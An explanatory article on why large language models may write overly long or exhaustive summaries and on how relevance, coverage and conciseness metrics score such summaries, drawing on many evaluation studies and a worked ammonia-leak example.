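# Verbose and exhaustive AI summaries, and how they are rated for relevance and coverage

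## How AI summaries are produced and rated

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text while keeping what matters. For decades, most such programs copied key sentences from the text, choosing them by word counts, position and cue phrases. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, instead write summaries in new words. Chat models built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have made summarising an everyday request. The Reuters Institute's international survey *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, and that 34% of those users have them summarise it.

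A summary can fail by leaving out something the reader needed, or by keeping so much that it saves little time over reading the original. Whether large chat models tend to keep too much, and whether doing so lowers or raises their scores on the usual ratings, depends a good deal on what a summary is for and how people score it.

Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of the source "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important". Selecting means leaving things out, and generalising means replacing several details with something shorter, as when a list of twelve council votes becomes "the council approved most of the plan". Sparck Jones argued that what is important depends on who will use the summary, in what situation, and for what purpose, and concluded that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are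 for". In one of the paper's examples, a service summarises book reviews for public librarians, who have to decide what to buy. They need to know which aspects of the book the reviewer considered and what the reviewer thought of it. The book's author would probably want a summary of the same review to keep something else.

People who write summaries seem to think that the right detail and length depend on the reader. A participant interviewed for *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022) could not tell which details would matter without knowing the audience. In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of data workers who used AI to summarise their analyses for others, six of ten participants adjusted the length to suit their readers. One of them complained that a regenerated summary was too short.

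Chat models often get much less guidance. Users typically paste in a document with a line like "summarise this", which specifies no reader, purpose or length. Prompts in research can be nearly as bare. The one in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a word limit but no reader or purpose. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared detailed prompts with a "minimal" one, a single sentence asking for a summary. On 120 documents, the models did slightly worse against human-written summaries when given the minimal prompt. The human summaries' win rate rose from 71% with detailed prompts to 75% with the minimal one on informativeness, and from 49% to 53% on conciseness.

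A study of a related task provides some evidence of what people leave out of their requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. They looked at 203 cases in which the user reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The added information was most often about scope, but in a third of the 176 cases it was about preferences such as the format of the answer. The users were asking research questions, not requesting summaries, and the sample includes only cases where the user tried again, so it can't show how often a first request is good enough.

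When a prompt leaves a requirement out, the model falls back on its defaults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on three tasks other than summarization (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) by omitting requirements from the prompt and checking whether the output met them anyway. Models met an unstated requirement almost every time in 41.1% of cases. That figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. The defaults also changed between versions of the same model. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable output when the prompt did not ask for it. On summary length, *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT for Query or Aspect-based Text Summarization* (2023), an early experiment with a version of ChatGPT that is long obsolete, found that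 dropping the words "within one short sentence" from a prompt made the summaries much longer, some of them about as long as the article.

### Ways of rating a summary

The most direct way to rate a summary is to ask people to score it. Liu and colleagues showed annotators a source document with six summaries of it, one by a human and five by models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without saying which was which. Three annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness (whether its claims are true), coherence and conciseness. Under the written guidelines, a 5 for informativeness requires all the major points and the key supporting details, while a 1 for conciseness means that the text is highly repetitive or full of irrelevant content. SummEval, a widely used collection described in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), has expert and crowd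 ratings of 1,600 news summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One study may therefore use a "relevance" score where another uses "informativeness" and "conciseness", and these categories don't match exactly.

A rater can also choose between two summaries, which shows which one they prefer but not why. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, had annotators compare every pair of summaries of the same source, then computed win rates, the share of comparisons that each system won. GPT-4 and its predecessors beat the human-written references. Liu and colleagues, with newer models and different documents, had annotators rank all six summaries and derived win rates from the rankings. The human summaries beat every model, winning between 66% and 90% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that a single overall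 choice lets raters favor smooth prose over good content. That may well be true of the earlier result, but their own win rates also come from overall rankings, though annotators made these after scoring each quality separately.

Both methods are slow and expensive because they need people. An automatic substitute is to measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary written by a human. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that overlap measures, along with some later relatives, dominated the field for decades. The best known, ROUGE, counts the words and short phrases that the two texts share. If the reference has "the minister resigned" and the summary has "the minister quit", the summary loses credit even though the meaning is the same. Pu and colleagues wanted the field to abandon ROUGE, and Liu and colleagues report that it tracks human judgement less well on LLM-written text.

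The newer substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the source and the summary and returns a score or a choice. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) explains that LLM judges are used because they handle paraphrase, and meaning in general, better. Their instructions can be much like those for human raters. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), the judge scores summaries from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and the conciseness score drops if a summary is far too short or far too long.

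Liu and colleagues compared five such judges with their human annotators. For pairs of summaries of the same document, the judges agreed with the human majority 79% to 84% of the time on informativeness, but only 72% to 78% on conciseness. The lower agreement is a problem for studying verbose summaries, because conciseness ratings should identify them. *Blind to the Human Touch* tested nine small models as judges and found that they favoured their own summaries and that the order of presentation affected their judgements. Some judges also show length bias, scoring longer text higher regardless of its quality.

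### Precision and recall

Much of the argument about long summaries comes down to two measures, recall and precision. Suppose a shopper has a list of ten items and buys sixteen, eight of which were on the list. Recall is the share of the list that the shopper bought, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of the purchases that were on the list, which is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Buying everything in the shop would give perfect recall but very low precision. If the shopper bought only one item from the list, precision would be perfect and recall would be 10%.

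Raters or a model mark the key facts that belong in a good summary. Recall measures coverage, the share of those facts that the summary includes. Precision corresponds roughly to conciseness, the share of the summary that carries important content. A summary that repeats its source word for word has perfect recall, so recall alone isn't enough to identify a good summary.

Someone has to write the list, and if Sparck Jones is right, different readers would write different lists for the same document. A detail that lowers precision for one reader may be what another reader wants. Researchers also differ on what counts as a hit. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored AI recaps of motor races against the race data and defined precision as the share of claims that the data could confirm. Recaps by one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a recall of 0.42 and a precision of 0.49, so they missed more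 than half of what they should have contained, and about half of their claims had no support in the data. This kind of precision catches unsupported claims but would not catch a needless detail that is true, because the data would confirm it.

### How chat models learn what to write

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer requests well. Developers train it to do so afterwards, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a rating method scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most of what applies to rating summaries therefore applies to this scoring too, except that quirks in the rating method now shape the model.

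In the classic version the score comes from a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, ask people which they prefer, and fit a second model that gives each response a number, *r*. The usual fitting rule treats the chance that a person prefers response A to response B as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score millions of responses that no person will read. Its scores reflect whatever influenced the raters, including factors they might not have defended if asked.

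Some developers also collect ratings of separate qualities. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, includes a score for verbosity relative to what the request called for. Under its guidelines, a response with a lot of extra material gets the top verbosity score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". The score therefore doesn't distinguish padding (words that add no information) from exhaustiveness (true detail that the reader doesn't need).

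Training can also use a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that an LLM judge checks each response against. For a summary of a drug trial, the criteria might include stating how many patients took part and naming the most common side effect. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Developers already train research agents this way. DR Tulu, the agent in Wen and colleagues' conversations, was trained with rubrics that changed during training. Many criteria require only that something be present, so a response can meet them by adding text. The additions lower its score only if the rubric has a criterion against them.

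### The account in four claims

Put together, these pieces suggest an explanation of why an exhaustive summary might score well in one evaluation and badly in another. It's easy to accept or reject as a whole, but it consists of four claims that need different evidence:

1. Some leading models put more into a summary than its readers need.
2. The extra material raises coverage.
3. The extra material lowers relevance, roughly the degree to which a summary contains the important content and only that.
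4. The scoring rule decides whether the result counts as better.

Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. A word count can't show that models include too much, because how much a summary should include depends on the reader. A long summary may suit someone who will never read the source.

Extra length does not necessarily raise coverage, because the added words may be padding or facts that are not on the list used to measure it. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* reports an example from a task in which models explained race data rather than summarised a document. When the prompt told them to state every fact the data supported, the models wrote more, but their average recall of the important facts fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of five models improved.

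Relevance scores might not fall as coverage rises. Raters may not mind additional true detail, or may take "relevance" to mean staying on topic. Verbosity could instead lower the score for conciseness, or go unpenalized if the score sheet doesn't measure it.

Any scoring rule that rewards both coverage and relevance will rank a summary first if it is better on both, so the choice of rule matters only when one summary has better coverage and the other has better relevance. For example, suppose a source has ten key facts. One summary states twenty facts, nine of them key, for a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.45. A shorter one states eight facts, six of them key, for a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.75. The plain average of recall and precision is 0.675 for both, so the longer summary ranks first if the rule gives even slightly more weight to recall, and second if it gives slightly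 more weight to precision.

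## What relevance, coverage and conciseness measure

Researchers use "relevance" in at least three senses, and an exhaustive summary necessarily does badly in only one of them. Coverage and conciseness have clearer definitions, because a rater with a list of key facts can measure both by counting.

### Relevance

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known definition of relevance for summaries, "selection of important content from the source". It instructed annotators that a summary "should include only important information" and that they had to penalise redundancies and excess information.

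SummEval's definition of relevance requires a summary to include the important content (recall) and exclude the rest (precision). Annotators rated both with one number from 1 to 5, so a 3 could go to a summary that missed a main point or to one that buried the main points in detail. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns SummEval's wording into a five-level rubric for LLM judges, under which one minor omission and one slightly peripheral detail lead to the same score. The paper's short description of relevance, whether the summary keeps the important content, omits the requirement to exclude the rest.

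The definition doesn't specify how to weigh excess against omission, so raters must decide for themselves. This may help explain why relevance was one of the two qualities on which SummEval's experts disagreed most, though Fabbri and colleagues suggest only that it is subjective. LLM judges seem to differ in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues found that LLaMA 3 70B tended to call longer summaries irrelevant when experts had accepted them, while GPT-4 was harsh on one- or two-sentence summaries that left out key details.

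Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, defined relevance differently. They had models summarise the parts of interviews and council meetings that dealt with a given topic, and counted a summary as relevant if it kept to that topic. On their five-point scale, a 5 meant no off-topic content and a 3 meant that half of the summary was off topic. Annotators disagreed so often that Tang and colleagues merged 3, 4 and 5 into a single passing score, so a summary that is half off topic can count as fully relevant. No amount of true detail about the topic lowers the relevance score. Their other two ratings, for factual consistency and completeness, don't penalise extra detail either.

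In a third sense, relevance means only that the summary includes the needed information, whatever else it contains. The relevance scale in *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense. *Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision* (2020) avoids some of this confusion by rating relevance and succinctness separately. Its raters marked each sentence as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to the user's query, then scored the whole summary on how well it avoided unnecessary detail and redundant information.

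Extra material therefore lowers SummEval's relevance score almost by definition, provided annotators follow their instructions. It does not lower TofuEval's score as long as it is on topic. A study that reports "relevance" without giving the wording of its instructions is hard to use as evidence either way.

### Counting key facts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, considered SummEval's definitions of relevance and coherence too unclear for consistent scoring. They replaced the two with completeness, which is another name for coverage, and conciseness. Their method has three steps:

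1. People who know the field list the key facts. Each is a short statement of one piece of information, involving at most two or three people or things. If nobody has made a list, an LLM makes one by splitting a reference summary into at most 16 key facts.
2. An LLM receives the list and the summary, with the summary's sentences numbered. For each key fact, it decides whether the fact follows from the summary and, if so, gives the number of every sentence that supports it.
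3. A program calculates two fractions from the answers:

completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = sentences carrying at least one key fact / all sentences in the summary

Completeness counts facts while conciseness counts sentences, which causes trouble in some of the cases below.

The second step also involves judgement, because a summary may state a key fact less precisely than the list does. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which matches key facts in meeting minutes, counts a vaguer statement only if it keeps the essential content, so a summary that omits the central number, name or decision has missed the fact. If the key fact is that two workers went to hospital, "there were some injuries" doesn't count. The rule seems fair for a single fact, but it means a summary can lose coverage by generalising, which Sparck Jones counted as one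 of the two basic ways to summarise.

Song and colleagues tested the method on news summaries for which people had already listed and matched key facts. The correlation between the LLM's scores and the human ones was 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness, where 1 would be perfect. The human scores came from the same two formulas, applied to human annotations, so the test shows how well an LLM can match facts as people do, but not whether readers would find a summary with a high conciseness score concise.

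### An example

Suppose a company has a long report on an ammonia leak at one of its warehouses. Its managers want to prevent another leak, and these are their eight key facts:

1. Ammonia leaked from the cooling system on 3 March.
2. A corroded valve caused the leak.
3. The valve had missed its last inspection.
4. The gas alarm did not sound.
5. Two workers went to hospital.
6. Both have recovered.
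7. The warehouse closed for two days.
8. The company will replace all valves of this type by 30 April.

Summary A has six sentences:

> A corroded valve caused ammonia to leak from the warehouse's cooling system on 3 March. The valve had missed its last inspection. Two workers went to hospital and have since recovered. The company will replace all valves of this type by 30 April.

Summary B has twenty. The sentences that carry a key fact are in bold:

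> This summary covers the incident at the warehouse and its consequences. **Ammonia leaked from the cooling system on 3 March.** The morning shift had started at 06:00. Eleven people were in the building. The weather was dry, with a light wind from the west. A forklift driver noticed the smell at 09:40. **The gas alarm did not sound.** The supervisor ordered everyone out and called the fire service. Two fire engines arrived at 09:58. **Two workers went to hospital.** One is 34 and the other is 51. **Both have recovered.** **The cause was a corroded valve.** The valve was steel and dated from 2014. **It had missed its last inspection.** It is worth noting that inspections play an important part in safety. **The warehouse closed for two days.** Staff moved 40 pallets of frozen peas to another site. **The company will replace all valves of this type by 30 April.** Overall, the incident had several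 causes and a range of effects.

Summary A contains six of the eight key facts, so its completeness is 6/8, or 0.75. Each of its six sentences contains a key fact, so its conciseness is 6/6, or 1.0. Summary B contains all eight key facts, so its completeness is 1.0, but only 8 of its 20 sentences contain one, so its conciseness is 0.40.

Summary A leaves out the closure and the silent alarm. FineSurE weights these omissions equally, though a manager would probably mind missing the alarm far more. Summary B includes both facts, but a busy reader could easily miss the alarm among the shift times and the weather. Completeness doesn't depend on how easy a fact is to find.

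### Exhaustiveness, padding and redundancy

Nine of the twelve extra sentences in Summary B, including those about the forklift driver and the peas, are exhaustive because they give true details that the managers don't need. The other three are padding. These are the opening sentence, the remark about the importance of inspections and the closing sentence, which tell the reader practically nothing. Summary B has no redundancy, but it would if it later added that "the alarm failed to go off".

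An editor can remove padding and redundancy without knowing who will read the summary, but cutting exhaustive detail requires some idea of what the reader needs. *Controlling Context Factors in Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents* (Fonseca, 2024) similarly treats redundancy as something that can be judged from the document and summary alone, and conciseness as dependent on the task and audience.

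FineSurE's conciseness score drops when exhaustive detail or padding takes up whole sentences. It doesn't drop when key facts are repeated, because every sentence that supports a key fact counts toward the score. If Summary B's twelve extra sentences all restated the eight key facts, its conciseness would be 1.0, even at twenty sentences long. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses the same pair of scores and also lets one key fact match several sentences, so repetition doesn't lower its conciseness score either, even though it describes that score as separating meaningful content from "redundant or off-topic" content.

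SummEval's raters seemed to notice repetition. Systems that repeated more two-word phrases tended to get lower relevance scores, with a rank correlation of −0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between length and relevance was weak, at +0.16. However, the systems date from 2017 to 2019, and some repeated the same word several times in a row, as in "caught on camera camera camera". Current models rarely repeat themselves so crudely.

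*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric for chatbot answers with roughly the opposite strengths to FineSurE's conciseness score. It defines an answer as concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy. An LLM shortens the answer three times, separately paraphrasing the main ideas, extracting the most relevant sentences, and deleting every word it can spare. A further prompt checks that each version keeps the meaning and all the named entities, such as dates and places. The metric compares each version's length with the original's and averages the three results, so an answer that hardly shrinks counts as concise.

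ConCISE should therefore detect padding and redundancy, but it may miss true details that nobody needs, because they are part of the meaning and the check on dates and places protects many of them. In the experiment, GPT-4o added filler and repetition to answers about Wikipedia pages and was told not to add new facts. When people compared two answers, ConCISE's scores matched their judgment of which was more concise 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the LLM behind it, compared with 39% for an LLM that simply picked one. This is good evidence that ConCISE detects padding in answers to questions, but the experiment didn't cover summaries. It also couldn't show whether ConCISE detects exhaustiveness, because none of the answers were lengthened with extra facts.

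Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, target exhaustiveness directly. They object that FineSurE treats all facts as equal, so they have an LLM label each fact in the source as a main point or a supporting detail. Their fact preservation score is

(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts).

Suppose the managers' eight key facts are the main facts, and the full report also has 24 supporting facts. Summary B keeps 12 of the supporting facts and Summary A keeps none. Summary B scores 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 and Summary A scores 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75. A summary that kept every supporting fact would score zero, even if it had every main fact.

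The penalty may be too harsh. On a set of bug-report screenshots, summaries written by people averaged 0.40, lower than the averages for seven of the eight models tested. Perhaps those people summarised badly, but they may also have kept some supporting details because a reader would want them.

The table sets out how exhaustiveness, padding and redundancy affect each measure, going by its definition.

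| Measure | Exhaustiveness | Padding | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in Fabbri and colleagues | Lowers the score | Should lower the score | Lowers the score |
| Relevance in Tang and colleagues | No effect if on topic | No effect if on topic | No effect if on topic |
| Completeness in Song and colleagues | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Conciseness in Song and colleagues | Lowers the score if in separate sentences | Lowers the score if in separate sentences | No effect if a key fact is repeated |
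| ConCISE, from Ghafari and colleagues | Little effect | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Fact preservation in Fahimi and colleagues | Lowers the score | No effect | No effect |

Two studies that both report a model is "not concise" may have found different faults. A model that writes tight prose full of minor facts would score well on ConCISE and badly on FineSurE. The scores would be reversed for a model that keeps repeating the main point.

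### Hard cases

A short summary can consist entirely of trivia. An example is a summary made up of three sentences from Summary B: the shift started at 06:00, eleven people were in the building, and the weather was dry with a light wind. It contains none of the managers' key facts, so FineSurE scores it zero for both completeness and conciseness. This seems right, since even the short time spent reading it is wasted. ConCISE would probably give it a high score, because there is hardly a word to remove. It would also do well on a word count, so brevity is a poor measure of conciseness.

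Conversely, a long summary may contain only what the reader needs. If an engineer needs twenty facts about the leak to repair the system safely, a summary that states one in each of its twenty sentences scores 1.0 for both completeness and conciseness, provided that a person wrote the list of key facts and included all twenty. FineSurE's automatic list stops at 16, so at least four of the sentences would match no key fact, and conciseness could not exceed 0.80. The limit comes from guidelines for short news summaries and may well be harmless there, but for a long technical document it would make a summary look wordy even if the reader needed every sentence.

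Long sentences cause a different problem, because a sentence counts fully toward conciseness if it carries even one key fact. A one-sentence summary with ten facts, only one of them key, has a conciseness of 1/1, or 1.0. Joining all of Summary B's sentences with semicolons would raise its conciseness from 0.40 to 1.0 without removing any detail.

Counting facts instead of sentences fixes this. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, splits each summary into separate claims and measures the share that the reference summary supports. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) similarly calculates the conciseness of story summaries as the share of their facts that appear in a reference summary. Under either method, the crammed sentence would score about 0.10.

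Counting facts has its own drawbacks. Raters have to decide where one fact ends and the next begins. For example, "the valve was steel and dated from 2014" could be one fact or two. Repeated key facts still count as hits, and raters may not count padding at all if it makes no claim they could list. A false claim gets the same mark as a true but unneeded one, since the reference supports neither. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a summary has too much detail.

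### Key facts without a named reader

The 40 pallets of frozen peas are irrelevant to a manager who wants to prevent another leak, but they may matter a great deal to the company's insurer, because moving them probably saved the stock. Suppose the insurer's eight key facts are the leak, the corroded valve, the valve's age, the missed inspection, the silent alarm, the two workers in hospital, the closure and the peas. Summary A has only four of these, in four of its six sentences, so its completeness falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and its conciseness from 1.0 to 0.67. Summary B still scores 1.0 for completeness and 0.40 for conciseness.

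Exhaustive summaries have an advantage when the writer doesn't know the reader, because keeping nearly everything can protect coverage. The writer of a selective summary has to guess what one reader wants. How much that guess matters depends on how much readers differ in the points they want.

Readers may not agree much on which parts of an article are important. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarise 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and highlight the sentences they had used. When annotators were told only to cover what they thought most important, an average of 5.4 sentences per article were highlighted by at least one of the five annotators, but only 0.63 by at least three. When other annotators had to write summaries that answered three given questions, the average highlighted by at least three rose to 1.39.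 These figures may understate agreement, because an article can state the same fact in several sentences and annotators may have highlighted different ones. Even so, telling annotators what the summary was for more than doubled agreement, though they still disagreed on most choices.

Experts writing about their own field also differ in what they include. Fonseca compares two human-written reviews of the same scientific paper. One leaves out the background, while the other contrasts the paper with earlier work and leaves out the results. Either review would lose marks if it were scored against a list of key facts taken from the other.

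Song and colleagues accept that priorities vary by field, so they prefer lists made by people. They would have the list for a medical conversation include all the symptoms and the doctor's recommended treatment, and the list for a sales call include the customer's problem and the next steps. When an LLM derives the list from a reference summary, the list reflects the priorities of whoever wrote that summary. In their test, using lists made by an LLM reduced the correlation with human scores from 0.69 to 0.57 for completeness and from 0.51 to 0.44 for conciseness.

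Tang and colleagues narrowed the choice of key points by naming a topic, and had one annotator write the list because they found it impractical to merge lists from several people. The list reflects one person's view of what matters, but because it is written first, annotators can judge every summary of a document by the same standard. When annotators had instead rated completeness directly on a five-point scale, their idea of an ideal summary shifted with the summaries they had just read. Comparing summaries against the managers' list can show that Summary B covers more of it than Summary A, but not that the list is right for anyone else.

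Cachola and colleagues tried to improve measures of relevance and coverage by specifying the reader. In their example, a researcher reading a paper on vaccines may need the methods and statistics, while a family doctor may need the advice for patients. They had an LLM work out what a reader with a given role, expertise and question would need. "Persona recall" is the share of those needs that a summary meets, and "persona precision" is the share of its claims that are relevant to that reader. Twenty volunteers then asked questions from their own work and chose between summaries written in reply. Both scores agreed with the volunteers' choices slightly less often than chance would predict.

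Part of the problem may be that the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Prometheus 7B, are weak by current standards. Cachola and colleagues put more blame on the method, which assumes that the LLM correctly guesses a reader's needs and treats every need as equally important. The reader profiles did contain useful information. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one summary with a volunteer's profile and one without it, the odds were nearly two to one that the volunteer would prefer the summary written with the profile, though with so few volunteers the true odds could be close to even.

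## How much leading models put into a summary

A word count shows whether a summary is longer than the user asked for. It is harder to check whether it includes things the reader doesn't need. Most researchers settle for comparing model summaries with human ones, but people sometimes include too much as well.

### When the prompt gives a length

Scientists who write review articles sometimes add a note under a bibliography entry to say what the cited paper contributed. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these notes and had five open-weight models write their own versions from the papers' abstracts. They gave the models the word count of the human note with each abstract and asked for an annotation "around the provided length".

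The human notes averaged 25 words, compared with 29 for Gemma 3, 43 for Llama 4, 60 for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for gpt-oss (an open-weight model from OpenAI), and 153 for Qwen3. Lyu and Ke report that every model except Gemma 3 significantly exceeded the intended length.

Some of these averages are poor guides to the length of a typical summary. Llama 4 occasionally repeated a phrase over and over, and Qwen3 sometimes printed its reasoning even though Lyu and Ke had switched that off. Llama 4's summaries averaged 43 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 765. Just 23 runaway outputs of 30,000 words each would produce both figures, and the other 35,598 summaries would then average about 24 words, almost exactly what the prompt asked for. The real runaway outputs surely varied more in length, but the average isn't evidence that Llama 4 usually wrote too much.

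The result for gpt-oss is much better evidence. Its standard deviation was only 23 words, so most of its summaries must have been well over the target.

The prompt may have caused some of the excess. It put the label "Word count" right after the abstract, and in one leaked passage of reasoning, Qwen3 interpreted the number as the length of the abstract. Qwen3 still aimed for 11 words, but its first draft had 61, which it estimated as "around 40".

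An example from Lyu and Ke illustrates what the extra words contain. The paper being summarized reported that DNA damage can make nerve cells in mice behave like ageing cells. The human note states the main finding in 14 words. The summary by gpt-oss uses more than 80 and includes the strain of mouse, the percentages of different nerve cells affected, six signs of damage, and the effects of diet and two genetic changes. All of these details come from the abstract, so the summary is exhaustive rather than padded. Llama 4's version ends with a sentence about "new insights" and a promising treatment strategy, which the abstract doesn't mention.

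The full set of summaries shows the same pattern for gpt-oss. Software counted 6.3 named entities, such as names and quantities, per hundred words of its summaries, compared with 5.6 in the human notes and between 3.5 and 4.9 for the other models. At the average lengths, that is roughly four entities per gpt-oss summary and between one and two per human note. The gpt-oss summaries were longer at least partly because they contained more specifics.

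This shows that gpt-oss wrote more than the prompt asked for, but not that it wrote more than a reader would want. The human notes were for specialists who already had a review article. A reader new to the field might well prefer 60 words to 25.

### When the test is what belongs in the summary

*TracSum* comes closer to testing whether the content is needed. It asks models to summarise one aspect of a melanoma trial, such as the side effects or the length of treatment, from the published paper's abstract. The prompt included two worked examples. Summaries are scored on coverage, the share of the reference summary's claims that the model included, and conciseness, the share of the model's claims that the reference supports.

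| Model | Coverage (%) | Conciseness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 | 55.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8 | 67.6 |

Six of the eight models did clearly better on coverage than on conciseness, GPT-4o mini did about equally well on both, and Llama 3.1 8B did better on conciseness. The paper interprets this as a sign that models tend to include more than the reference does, perhaps because they can see the whole abstract and pick up loosely related material.

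The gap between the two scores is weak evidence for that, since it averages only three points and can grow without a summary becoming any less focused. *TracSum* includes a system that picks out the relevant sentences and then summarises only those. When the system was also given the whole abstract, its coverage rose from 67.1% to 79.8%, while its conciseness barely fell, from 68.4% to 67.2%. The gap widened almost entirely because the system included more of what it was supposed to include. The result also counts against the paper's explanation, at least for that system, which had been trained on this task.

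The conciseness scores are more informative. Between 29% and 45% of the models' claims had no support in the reference. Some of those claims were probably false rather than unneeded, and the automatic checker made mistakes, in one case missing a patient count that was in both texts. Another model, Mistral Large, drafted the references, and annotators revised only the 21% that had scored poorly or divided the raters. A claim could therefore count as surplus partly because it was missing from Mistral Large's draft.

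In the human evaluation reported in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), summaries by experts and by a version of Claude Sonnet tied for conciseness at 9.52, ahead of GPT-4o at 8.76 and Llama 3.1 at 8.48. Llama 3.1 lost points most often for unnecessary and repeated information. Although their summaries were less concise, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also scored below the experts for completeness.

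In 2024, leaving out key facts was a more obvious fault in AI summaries than including unnecessary material. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) had people match key facts to 2,025 summaries that nine models wrote of news, meetings, reports and other texts. GPT-4 Turbo had the best coverage, at 66.3%, and scored 85.5% on conciseness. The other eight models also scored higher on conciseness than on coverage. Like FineSurE, this method counts facts for coverage and sentences for conciseness, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. All nine models are long out of date.

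### When a few words would do

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which almost everyone would agree on how short the answer should be. None of them asks for a summary. There are 126 factual questions with a very short answer, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages with little or no meaning, such as "help" or a row of dots, where the best response is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification.

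For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about what that was. The score for a response is

excess = max(0, length of the response − length of the minimal answer),

measured in characters. If the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer is "0", so a 147-character reply about atmospheric pressure and impurities has an excess of 146. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on the three kinds of prompt.

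Scores for the 76 entries, which include some models both with and without reasoning, ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Among leading models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 226. An excess of 97 characters is about one sentence, so responses from the first two were typically only a little too long. Some individual responses had far more excess. Gemini 3 Flash answered the message "42" by describing the number's significance, including its links to the element molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

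YapBench is good evidence that chat models add material nobody asked for, but it's a poor basis for predicting how they summarise. Within the benchmark, verbosity depended on the request: GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on the near-meaningless messages. Borisov and colleagues could agree on a minimal answer because their questions had one. A summary has no minimal version unless someone specifies the reader, and a true detail that is unnecessary after the answer "Jupiter" may be the kind of information a summary is meant to include.

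### Novels and court cases

When the sources were much longer, most models wrote less than people did. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared the Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. The prompt asked for "as many paragraphs as needed", so the models could choose the length. The Wikipedia summaries averaged 990 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only Llama 4 Scout (1,257) and GPT 5.4 (1,187) averaged more. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 696, and the other six ranged from 225 to 591.

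These averages understate how much the models write when they have the book, because half of the prompts gave only the title and author, to test what the models remembered. Those prompts produced much shorter summaries. With the full text, the nine models averaged 763 tokens, or 860 if the prompt included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. Both figures are still below the human average, but when given the full text, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have come closer to human length than it did overall, and GPT 5.4 may have exceeded human length by more.

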